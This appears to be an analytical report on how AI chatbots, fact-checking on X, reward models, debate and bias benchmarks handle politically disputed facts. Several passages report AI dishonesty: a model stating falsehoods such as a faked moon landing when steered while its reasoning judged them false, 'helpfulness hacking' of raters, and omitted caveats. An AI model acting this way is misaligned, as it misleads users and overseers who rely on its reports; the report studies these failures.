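An AI company could count the conversations directly, but it would have to decide what "political" means, which Shin left to the respondents. Someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe for a child may think of it as health advice, although the answer is politically disputed. The number of senators is a political topic, but nobody disputes the answer. To measure how much is disputed, a company would do better to count the questions that Democrats and Republicans answer differently than to count those that mention politics.

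The share would also vary over time. People presumably ask more political questions in the weeks before an election, when errors matter most, so a share measured in a quiet month could be far too low for those weeks.

### A small share with large stakes

Even a correct count would treat every question as equally important. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are politically disputed, and each of these matters 20 times as much as an ordinary answer. The disputed answers then make up

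(0.02 × 20) / (0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 1) = 29%

of the total stakes. If each mattered 49 times as much, they would make up half.

The multiple of 20 is open to doubt. Undisputed questions include how much paracetamol to give a child and whether a cable can carry a certain current, and a wrong answer to either could kill someone. The answers to many disputed questions don't affect anything the user does. A disputed answer may also change fewer minds, because people on one side already distrust it. If it were half as likely to influence the user, the multiple would fall from 20 to 10, and disputed questions' share of the stakes would fall to 17%.

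But counting users one at a time may understate the stakes of political questions. If a chatbot gives millions of voters the same wrong information about a candidate, it could change the result of an election, which affects people who never used the chatbot. Errors about medicine doses are more likely to harm people one by one.

### How quickly a subject becomes disputed

The disputed share is small today but could grow, because disputes spread to new subjects. For example, by July 2020, about six months after the first confirmed American case of COVID-19, Democrats and Republicans already held different beliefs about the disease, and offering money for correct answers hardly changed those beliefs.

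Most Americans of both parties had considered vaccines ordinary medical advice, although Shen and colleagues already included the measles vaccine in their 2017 questions. From the first months of 2021, Republicans were less willing than Democrats to take the COVID-19 vaccines. The claim about Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles started from one screenshot and spread even faster.

Disputes can also fade or change direction. Few people now argue about unemployment under Reagan, for example. Rholes and Wabitsch found that the partisan gap in inflation expectations reverses when the other party takes power.

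The disputed share therefore depends on how quickly subjects enter and leave dispute. If a share a of undisputed subjects becomes disputed each year, and a share b of disputed ones stops being disputed, the disputed share settles at

a / (a + b)

If undisputed topics become disputed at a rate (a) of 0.5% and disputes end at a rate (b) of 20%, the disputed share settles at 2.4%. If polarisation doubled a to 1%, the share would settle at 4.8%. If disputes also lasted twice as long, so that b fell to 10%, it would reach 9.1%. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

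Political disputes that reach new subjects cause a practical problem for AI developers even if disputed questions remain few overall. A developer who avoided disputed subjects in 2019 would have had little reason to exclude questions about how respiratory viruses spread. A year later, many users would have seen the same answers as partisan, though a change in political mood is no reason to change an answer. Before the dispute began, the developer would have needed a way to defend those answers, such as showing the evidence behind them.

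### What follows from a small share

The objection to AI truthfulness generalises from the claims that fact-checkers choose, so it is much weaker if only a small share of what people ask about is politically disputed. A developer could train a system on chemistry, dates, computer code and the contents of laws without a referee that both parties accept. Evidence from surveys and news quizzes makes it likely that most factual questions are similarly undisputed, though nobody has measured the share well for chatbots.

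Even if only a small share of questions were disputed, the developer would still have to decide who should judge the answers to them. The small share could also hide poor answers to those questions in an overall score. If 2% of questions were disputed, a system that was right on 99% of undisputed questions and only 60% of disputed ones would score 98.2% overall. A benchmark that left out disputed questions would not detect the problem at all, so developers should report the two scores separately.

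Agreement on a fact can also shift the dispute to who is responsible for it. *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan-Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard, 2019) found in four experiments in several countries that strong partisans who accept the same facts still disagree about who deserves the credit or blame. A user who learns from a chatbot that unemployment has fallen may next ask whether the president caused it. Official statistics show whether unemployment fell, but whether the president caused it depends on what would have happened under someone else.

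## Chatbots as fact-checkers on X

Most conversations with chatbots are private. On X, though, anyone can tag a chatbot under a post, ask whether the post is true and get a public answer, so researchers can see which claims people doubt and how the chatbots respond.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected English-language requests for fact-checks sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Grok is made by Elon Musk's AI company, and Perplexity by an AI search company of the same name. The latest version of the paper counts 1,555,275 requests, according to Wack and Warren. An earlier version counted about 1.67 million, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found a higher share, 17.8% of 169,137 exchanges with Grok in spring 2025, but they included other languages and used a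 language model to judge what each user wanted. They also found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone except the person who asked.

Grok is much faster than Community Notes. In Wack and Warren's sample of requests from early 2026, it typically answered in about a minute. Only 3.3% of the posts people asked about had a visible note by October, and those notes typically appeared more than seven hours after the first question.

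No editor picks the claims, either, because Grok answers whatever people ask. When it gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. In Altuncu and colleagues' dataset, professional fact-checkers, who mostly look for falsehoods, rated only 8% of claims true. But sceptical users often have little to check, because only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

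### Who asks, and whose posts the chatbots call false

People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts, and both chatbots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate.

This fits the evidence from Community Notes and from Republican raters of news sites. It is hard to attribute to Grok's makers, who wanted a chatbot that was "not woke". But Grok's verdicts are not Republican judgments just because many Republicans use it, and they could reflect bias in its training data or in the news articles it searches.

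Users also chose which posts to ask about, so selection could explain part of the gap, as it could with PolitiFact's tallies. They may have asked about ordinary Democratic posts but only the most outlandish Republican ones.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues also hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts. The results changed considerably between versions of the paper:

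| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a professional | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Perplexity's agreement with a professional | 57.7% | – |
| Professionals' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

The later figures come from Wack and Warren, who give none for Perplexity. Grok's shortfall fell from 9.5 points, which was statistically significant, to 1.4, which could easily be chance in a sample of 188. More than half of this change came from the professionals agreeing less with one another. Wack and Warren attribute the 57.9% to "Grok-3" without saying whether this was the chatbot on X or the version sold to developers. In the February paper, the developer versions agreed with professionals more often than the chatbot on X did, so the improvement may partly reflect a switch from the chatbot to a developer version.

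The 57.9% does not mean that Grok was wrong about the other 42% of posts. Suppose there are three possible verdicts (true, mixed and false), and each professional gives the right one 75% of the time and otherwise picks one of the wrong ones at random. If they make their mistakes independently, two professionals will agree on

0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59.4%

of posts, close to the real figure. A chatbot that was right about every post would agree with a professional only 75% of the time. One that was right about 73% of posts would score 58%, roughly what Grok did.

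Professional fact-checkers may also make the same mistakes as each other, and a chatbot would then score better by repeating them. For example, if a chatbot had said in September 2020 that nobody could yet rule out that the coronavirus was engineered, it would have been marked wrong when checked against PolitiFact's verdict.

A simple agreement rate also counts all disagreements equally, even though calling a false post "mixed" is a smaller mistake than calling it true. Researchers could learn more from the posts on which all three professionals agreed, because a chatbot that contradicts all three is probably wrong.

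The two chatbots often disagreed. According to the February version, they agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one called the post true and the other false. On the remaining third, at least one gave an answer in between. Excluding those posts, the chatbots contradicted each other at least a fifth of the time (13.6 / 66.2). Wack and Warren found a similar rate when they used a Perplexity model to recheck a sample of Grok's clear verdicts. The model disagreed with 16% of the "true" verdicts and 20% of the "false" ones.

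By contrast, Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction between PolitiFact and Snopes in 749 claims. Those claims were probably better documented than a typical post on X, and so easier to agree on. Still, a Republican using Grok and a Democrat using Perplexity will sometimes get opposite answers about the same post.

### Chatbots from the other side

People might reject a fact-check from a chatbot that seems to oppose their politics. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested this with a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, both built from GPT-5.1. Each could search only news sites on its own side and had instructions to reflect that side's principles.

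They ran two experiments with 705 Americans in total. In the first, participants rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them true. They then asked one chatbot about four of the headlines and the other chatbot about the rest, and rated each headline again. The researchers didn't tell them that the chatbots had political leanings, but listed typical sources for each, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. In the second experiment, participants chose which chatbot to use.

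Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's. The chatbot's politics mattered only for true headlines slanted toward the other side. For example, when a conservative read a true headline with a liberal slant, confirmation from the left-leaning chatbot raised their trust less than confirmation from one they saw as moderate. This is sensible, because a left-leaning source might confirm such a headline whether or not it was true.

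People also changed their ratings when the chatbots were wrong or gave no clear answer. Martel and Rand's experiments with warning labels could not show this, because all their labels were correct. If people will believe a chatbot despite its politics, they can accept its errors as well as its corrections.

The two chatbots may have differed less than their politics suggest. Both had instructions to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, so conservatives who accepted the left-leaning chatbot's answer may have been responding to evidence that the right-leaning one would also have cited. Every participant used a chatbot between the two ratings, so some may have changed their answers because they guessed that the researchers expected it.

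A chatbot's politics can matter more when its name is well known. Renault and colleagues showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by chatbots and found that the fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones had in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Many people already have an opinion of Musk, and so perhaps of Grok, whereas nobody had heard of the chatbots that He and colleagues built. People can therefore dispute whether an AI company should judge what is true, even when both parties would accept the same answer from an unnamed chatbot.

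### AI-written Community Notes

AI programs now also write many of the visible notes on Community Notes. They wrote about 11% of them in December 2025 and 18% in early January 2026, according to Indicator. Indicator later found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. Miller and colleagues report that X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% in June. It uses two versions of Grok.

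AI programs add to the notes people write more than they replace them. Of the posts that had a visible note in June, 42% had notes only from AI programs and 30% had notes only from people. The number of notes written by people stayed fairly steady between September 2025 and March 2026, according to the R Street Institute. Grok's replies may threaten human participation more than the programs do. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found in a working paper, described by Indicator, that requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell below their previous trend in the three months after Grok arrived on X. Other changes on the platform could have contributed.

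AI-written notes have to pass the same bridging rule as human ones. In R Street's seven months of data, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Raters who usually disagree evidently like many of the AI notes. Perhaps the notes are more accurate, but they may also be more tactful, or the programs may choose easier posts.

### Whether the programs choose easier posts

The Community Writer submits notes on only a small share of the posts it considers. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and two others draft notes on those posts. Further models then reject most of the drafts. In June, the largest feed of candidates contained 682,889 posts, and the program submitted notes on 8,981 of them, or 1.3%. X showed a note from the program on 946 of those.

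The program also tracks how people rate its notes and deletes those that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters' time. Its notes made up 52% of visible notes but received only 22% of all ratings. But the program can delete a true note because the first few raters disliked it.

Miller and colleagues tried to make the comparison with people fairer by separately analyzing notes with enough ratings and by simulating what would have happened if the program had also deleted other writers' weak notes. These adjustments address differences in visibility and deletion, but they don't compare human and AI notes on the same posts.

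R Street's other measure has a similar problem. It counted only notes that raters had finally judged helpful or not helpful, to avoid penalising notes that lacked ratings. Of those, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were judged helpful. These figures imply about 18 of every 100 AI notes were helpful, 2 were not helpful and 80 were undecided. The measure ignores those 80, including any that failed because only one side liked them, so it cannot show how well AI notes win agreement on divisive subjects.

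In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared their AI program's notes with human notes on the same X posts. The program wrote 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the posts it had chosen. X showed 13.1% of the program's notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

People succeeded about twice as often on these posts as R Street found they did overall, and exactly as often as the AI programs in R Street's data. The choice of posts could therefore explain the whole gap R Street found between people and AI programs. This comparison is rough because the periods and samples differ, but it is a good reason not to assume that doubling the success rate means doubling the quality.

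### A fairer comparison

The program in the field test had its own disadvantage. It could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and by then people had often already written notes. Its notes typically got 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Because the scoring formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, Li and Bakker also compared the 108,169 individual ratings.

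On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes more favourably than the human ones. On X's rating scale from 0 to 1, their main model estimates the advantage of an AI note as

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

where f is the rater's viewpoint factor, negative on the left and positive on the right. The advantage is 0.104 for a rater in the exact centre, 0.100 at −0.5 and only 0.013 at +0.5. Above about 0.55, the formula predicts that raters will prefer the human notes. When Li and Bakker instead sorted raters into three groups, the estimated advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters on the right therefore accepted the AI notes about as readily as human notes, but hardly more so.

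The advantage in the centre fell to 0.066 when Li and Bakker adjusted for differences between posts. This suggests that easier posts explain part of the advantage, perhaps a third.

Li and Bakker also recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, so that both kinds of note had the same posts and the same raters. The AI notes still scored higher, averaging 0.21 against 0.18, but under these scores X would have shown only slightly more of them (2.4% against 1.9%), a difference that could be chance. Someone who rates several notes may also learn from the first one they read, and they could not tell which note each rater had read first.

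So the AI notes seem to be slightly better liked even on the same posts. But these comparisons include only posts the program wrote notes on. They don't show how it would have done on the posts it skipped, which may include many of the most disputed ones.

### Tone or accuracy

Raters can tick reasons for their ratings, and their choices suggest that tone matters. Li and Bakker found that people thought the AI notes used more neutral language and cited better sources. R Street found that raters praised AI notes for being direct, well sourced and neutral. Their most common criticism was that the notes were unnecessary.

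Suppose a person writes a note that says, "Another lie from this clown. The video is from 2019." An AI program writes, "This video was recorded in 2019, not this week," and links to the same source. Supporters of the person being insulted may approve only the second note, although both make the same factual claim. The polite note is more useful on X because more people will listen to it, but its higher score doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

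The results by topic are weak evidence that the program's advantage involves more than tone. The advantage was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. If politeness explained all of it, the advantage should have been similar on every topic. Li and Bakker suggest that the program does best where it can find authoritative sources. But people may write angrier notes about vaccines than about fake pictures, so tone could still explain the pattern.

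An experiment could separate the two by having a model rewrite notes written by people, without changing the claims or the links, and randomly showing raters one version or the other. Any difference in approval would come from the wording. Supernotes, a method that Miller and colleagues describe, is similar but changes more than the wording, because it combines several proposed notes on a post into one. Its developers tested it on recruited participants, not on X. A combined note may be clearer and better sourced than any of the originals, but if they all contain the same error, it probably will too.

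All these studies measure approval, so accuracy needs a separate check. A 2024 study found that 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it predates AI-written notes on X. Researchers could repeat it by giving fact-checkers a random sample of AI and human notes without revealing who wrote them. The sample should include undecided and deleted notes, because some of them may be accurate.

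X's own program has one useful check on evidence. If a draft note claims a picture is old, a model compares screenshots of the post and the page the note links to, and rejects the note unless the page contains the same picture. That should catch notes that hurried human raters might let through, such as one that dismisses a new photograph of a flooded station by linking to a story about an earlier flood.

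However, the same kind of model now often both answers users' questions and writes notes. When people ask "@grok is this true?" under a post, X treats this as a sign that the post may need a note and can pass the post to AI note writers, the largest of which uses Grok. Someone who sees Grok's reply and a note agree may think that two independent sources have checked the claim, when both may contain the same mistake. Human raters are supposed to catch the mistake, but they can only do so if they check the evidence themselves.

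## Training and testing AI models when the correct answer is disputed

Human raters decide which Community Notes X shows, whoever wrote them. Most chatbot answers reach the user without anyone rating them first, so the company has to decide during training which answers count as correct.

### Where ground truth enters

Developers test models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key. To train a model, they show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. People who care about accuracy will usually pick the one they think is true. People can't rate every answer a model gives during training, so developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in people's place.

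If a reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, it normally predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer an answer saying that COVID-19 came from animals to one saying that it came from a laboratory. The scores fit these choices best if the first answer scores ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher. Further training pushes the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers, so it may end up giving the first answer almost every time, even though 30% of the raters preferred the second. With a different 100 raters, it might have ended up giving the second answer almost every time instead.

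### Tests built from undisputed questions

SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI accepted only questions with a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. Two people answered each question independently, and OpenAI dropped any question on which they disagreed. These rules make grading easy but exclude most contested claims, so a model could side with one party on all of those claims and still get a perfect score.

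AA-Omniscience, a newer benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers 41 topics and lets a model decline to answer. Its net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored slightly higher. Mythos 5 declined more often, so it gave fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones.

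A model that has probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points from answering, so it should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. This discourages wild guesses. But a model that is only 55% sure, states its answer as fact and happens to be right gets the same point as one that was certain. The benchmark also needs an answer key, so it cannot grade unsettled questions.

The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only about 36% contained a factual error. More than half therefore failed without a factual error, and whether they deserved to fail depends on how Forum AI judged bias and sources.

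### A left lean from training on facts

Training a model only on undisputed facts might seem like a way to keep politics out of it. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that it can still give the model a political lean. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw false answers from language models
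- FEVER, which has facts taken from Wikipedia
- SciQ, which has science questions
- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that language models had written

For each dataset, they trained reward models from three sizes of the open model Pythia, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The larger models usually leaned further left.

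The lean varied a lot by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated an overall lean and an adjustment for each topic, and adding the two gives these gaps:

| Topic | Right-leaning score minus left-leaning score |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The reward models' gap in favour of the left is more than three times as large on labour unions, where people disagree mostly about values, as on climate change, where the scientific evidence strongly favours one side. If the models favoured the left simply because it is right more often, the gap should be especially large on climate change.

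The gaps also look small. If the scores are on the usual scale for reward models, a gap of 0.23 means the model prefers the left-leaning statement about 56% of the time. Training could still turn a small gap into a noticeable lean, because a chatbot learns to favour whatever scores higher.

Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations for the lean. The first was that the datasets contained political material. A search found such material in only about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones shared a writing style, such as using "not" more often. To test this, they trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the 4,000 generated statements, but not on the other three datasets.

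One remaining explanation is that Pythia learned from its original training text to associate factual writing with left-leaning opinions. Another is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, may have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual. Researchers could test the second explanation by having people from each party write their own side's statements. The tests of political bias that OpenAI and Anthropic have since published examine finished chatbots, so they can't show where the lean in these reward models came from.

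Dropping the truthfulness data would not solve the problem either. Fulay and colleagues also tested three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, and all three leaned left.

### Training for honesty

A developer could respond to disputed facts in several ways. The question "Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?" is a good test of these approaches because it has a true answer that nobody knows, and the official bodies that have studied it disagree.

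The developer could train the model to say what it believes. Suppose the model estimates a 30% chance that the virus came from a laboratory. It would be dishonest to tell Republicans 60% and Democrats 10% instead of giving everyone that estimate. A tester who knows nothing about the virus can catch this by asking the same question while posing as different users. Republicans and Democrats who disagree about the virus's origin can still agree that the model should give them both the same answer.

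Honesty depends only on what the model believes, so a developer can in principle aim for it even when the public disagrees about the facts.

Testers have to establish what a model believes, and the MASK benchmark infers this from the answers the model gives when nobody is pressuring it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did worse on this test than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when instructions steered it that way. In its written reasoning, it identified these claims as false but concluded that going along with them would do little harm.

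Testers can be confident that this was dishonest, because any capable model has learned that people landed on the moon. They would have much less basis for judging an answer about the origin of COVID-19. If human raters had marked down every answer that mentioned a laboratory, the model might have learned to answer "animals" both in neutral conditions and under pressure, whatever it believed, and it would then pass the test.

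Examining a model's internal activity may help testers check its honesty. Anthropic has a tool that translates this activity into text, and uses a second model to compare the translation with what the first model wrote. In some cases the model left out a caveat that its internal activity seemed to mark as important. The translations may be wrong, though, and the obvious way to check them is to use questions where the testers know the answer and can be sure the model has learned it. So a model can be honest even when people disagree about the facts, but testers need plenty of undisputed facts to check whether it is. Even then, a tool that works on questions about the moon landing may not work on subjects where training has pushed the model's answers in one direction.

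An honest model can still be overconfident, for example if it learned about the virus mainly from PolitiFact's 2020 verdict.

### Training for calibrated confidence

The developer could address overconfidence by training the model to be calibrated, using a penalty such as the Brier score. But nobody can score an answer about the virus's origin until the origin is known. The developer would have to train the model on questions with known answers, such as forecasts of events that have since happened, and hope that the calibration carries over to open questions.

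Good calibration overall can also hide a political bias. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 claims, half of which suit Republicans and half Democrats:

| Claims that suit | Number | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Democrats | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Both groups together | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The model is perfectly calibrated across all 100 claims, but it is too confident in claims that suit Republicans and not confident enough in claims that suit Democrats. A developer would notice this only by checking the two groups separately.

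### Reporting the evidence and who disagrees

A user who distrusts the model has little reason to accept its figure of 30%. The model could instead give the evidence, such as the early cases around the market in Wuhan, the fact that no infected animal was found there, the WHO experts' findings and the CIA's low-confidence judgement in favour of a laboratory. Users on both sides can check statements about this evidence, and a grader can score them, even though nobody can score a conclusion about the origin of COVID-19.

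The model still has to choose what to include. If it mentioned only the CIA, the FBI and the Energy Department, readers would think American intelligence agencies all favoured a laboratory origin, even if every sentence were true. If it gave a politician's opinion as much space as the findings of the WHO experts, readers might not realise that only the experts had spent years studying the evidence. The developer could test the selection by asking readers what they think the agencies concluded.

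This approach works worst on claims that people dispute but the evidence has settled. A chatbot could make a settled question sound open by saying, "County records show that Spencer Pratt gained votes in the update, but many people dispute this," even though both parts of that sentence are true.

### Rewarding answers that both sides rate well

The developer could also let people with opposing views decide what counts as a good answer. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this for AI-written notes through a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would rate a note. The system would combine these predictions to estimate the note intercept, the score X uses to decide which notes to show, and the estimate would be the AI writer's reward.

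A developer could use the same method for a chatbot's answers. Suppose half the raters are on the left and half on the right, with viewpoint factors of −1 and +1, and the global mean is 0.5. With many raters, the intercept is then roughly the average rating minus 0.5. These are invented ratings for three answers about the virus:

| Answer | Left | Right | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Scientists are still investigating where the virus came from." | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
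| "The evidence favours an animal origin, but nobody has ruled out a laboratory accident." | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| "The virus came from a laboratory." | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.05 |

The overconfident third answer rightly comes last, but the first answer beats the second even though it tells the user almost nothing. Li and colleagues warn that AI writers may converge on this kind of bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style, framing or line of research. That might make the notes more varied, but a novel note can still leave out important facts. Giving credit for each relevant fact that a grader can verify might work better.

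Li and colleagues also warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate. This could get worse as models improve, because a better model can assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim.

Their paper is a proposal, but X already does something similar. Miller and colleagues report that one of the two models behind X's Community Writer had extra training based on which notes people had found helpful. They found that 29% of the ratings on the program's notes went to notes that X ended up showing, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the program also filters its drafts and deletes notes that do badly early on. X prohibits developers from using its content to train frontier models, so other companies may find the method hard to copy and would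 probably have to recruit their own raters.

The bridging rule also rejects many accurate notes. According to a report cited by Mohammadi and colleagues, X never showed 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 American election. A model trained on the same rule would learn not to write such notes.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses "reinforcement learning from community feedback" to describe training with rewards based on citations. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets rather than whether opposing groups agree about it, so the term doesn't always imply bridging.

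### AI debate in front of biased judges

Raters might judge disputed answers better if they heard the case against each one. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Some safety researchers hope debate favours the truth because a false claim is harder to defend against a capable opponent.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate with 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. Participants judged whether claims about the disease, drawn from a set of 121, were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question them. In another 448, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time.

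| Share of correct judgements | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Single adviser, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Rahman and colleagues' abstract gives improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare debate with the single adviser. The first is large mainly because the adviser made mainstream judges less accurate, and the second could easily be due to chance.

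The sceptics were also nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges before they heard any arguments, so the claims can't have divided the two groups much. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones, which a sceptic has no particular reason to deny. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that debate would help with a claim like the one about Pratt's votes.

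The judges' confidence estimates improved less impressively than their accuracy. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with the adviser. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

Rahman and colleagues could measure all this only because experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers. In a debate about the origin of COVID-19, an experiment could show which side was more persuasive, but not whether the judges had moved towards the truth. Persuasiveness is an unreliable guide to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and extra length, taken together, moved human verdicts towards the side using them, whether or not it was right. Models may also argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, according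 to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), though the judge in that study was another AI model.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for even-handedness

AI companies also test whether their chatbots treat the two political sides alike. American companies have had an extra reason to do so since July 2025, when an executive order aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

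OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five versions that range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. A second model grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
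- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI's two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than its earlier ones. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes and computer code. If 1% of all responses were about politics, up to 1% of those political responses could be biased by the same estimate.

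Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request might ask for an argument in favour of Republican health policy, and the other for an argument in favour of Democratic health policy. A grading model checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. In November 2025 the scores were:

| Model | Even-handedness |
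|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The comparison was slightly unequal because the Claude models had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without such instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came from humorous stories and requests to persuade the user, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles disputed facts.

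In Anthropic's 2025 test of political bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded pairs of answers for even-handedness and agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they share a bias, as two fact-checking organisations can. Models can also interpret the task differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer was neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

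Both companies have also published what they want their models to do. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, and its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026, updated in October) says that the model should not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users in a particular direction. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic, and to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus".

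The effect of Anthropic's rule depends on whose consensus counts. If it is the general public's, a false rumour could be included as one of the perspectives once enough people believed it. If it is that of people who have investigated the question carefully, Claude can present several views on the origin of COVID-19 but only one on whether Pratt received votes in the update. The second reading fits better with the demand for accuracy.

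### When even-handedness conflicts with accuracy

Even-handedness and accuracy rarely conflict when people disagree about values. A chatbot can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty without saying anything false. It can also make a serious case for either side of a factual dispute, such as the origin of COVID-19, but it shouldn't present the two cases as equally strong.

The conflict is sharpest when the facts are settled. Suppose one user asks a chatbot for evidence that the Los Angeles update left out Pratt's votes, and another asks for evidence that it included them. The chatbot can give the second user the county's records, but it would have to invent evidence of similar strength for the first. It can still be equally polite and thorough with both, and explain to the first how the misleading screenshot came about.

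The five faults OpenAI tests for do not include factual errors, and Anthropic's score doesn't measure accuracy either. Anthropic's score of 98.3% means that only about 23 of 1,350 pairs were rated uneven. There may be few pairs in which the evidence strongly favors one side, the grader may look mainly at how much effort went into each answer, or the model may make weak cases look stronger than they are. The score alone doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

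Some training goals could also conflict. One character trait Anthropic has used in training is to answer so that nobody could tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal. That works for opinions, but many people on X would take the correct answer about Pratt's votes as a sign of liberal politics, even though a Trump administration prosecutor gave the same answer. A model that followed this trait too strictly would start to hedge on factual questions like this one.

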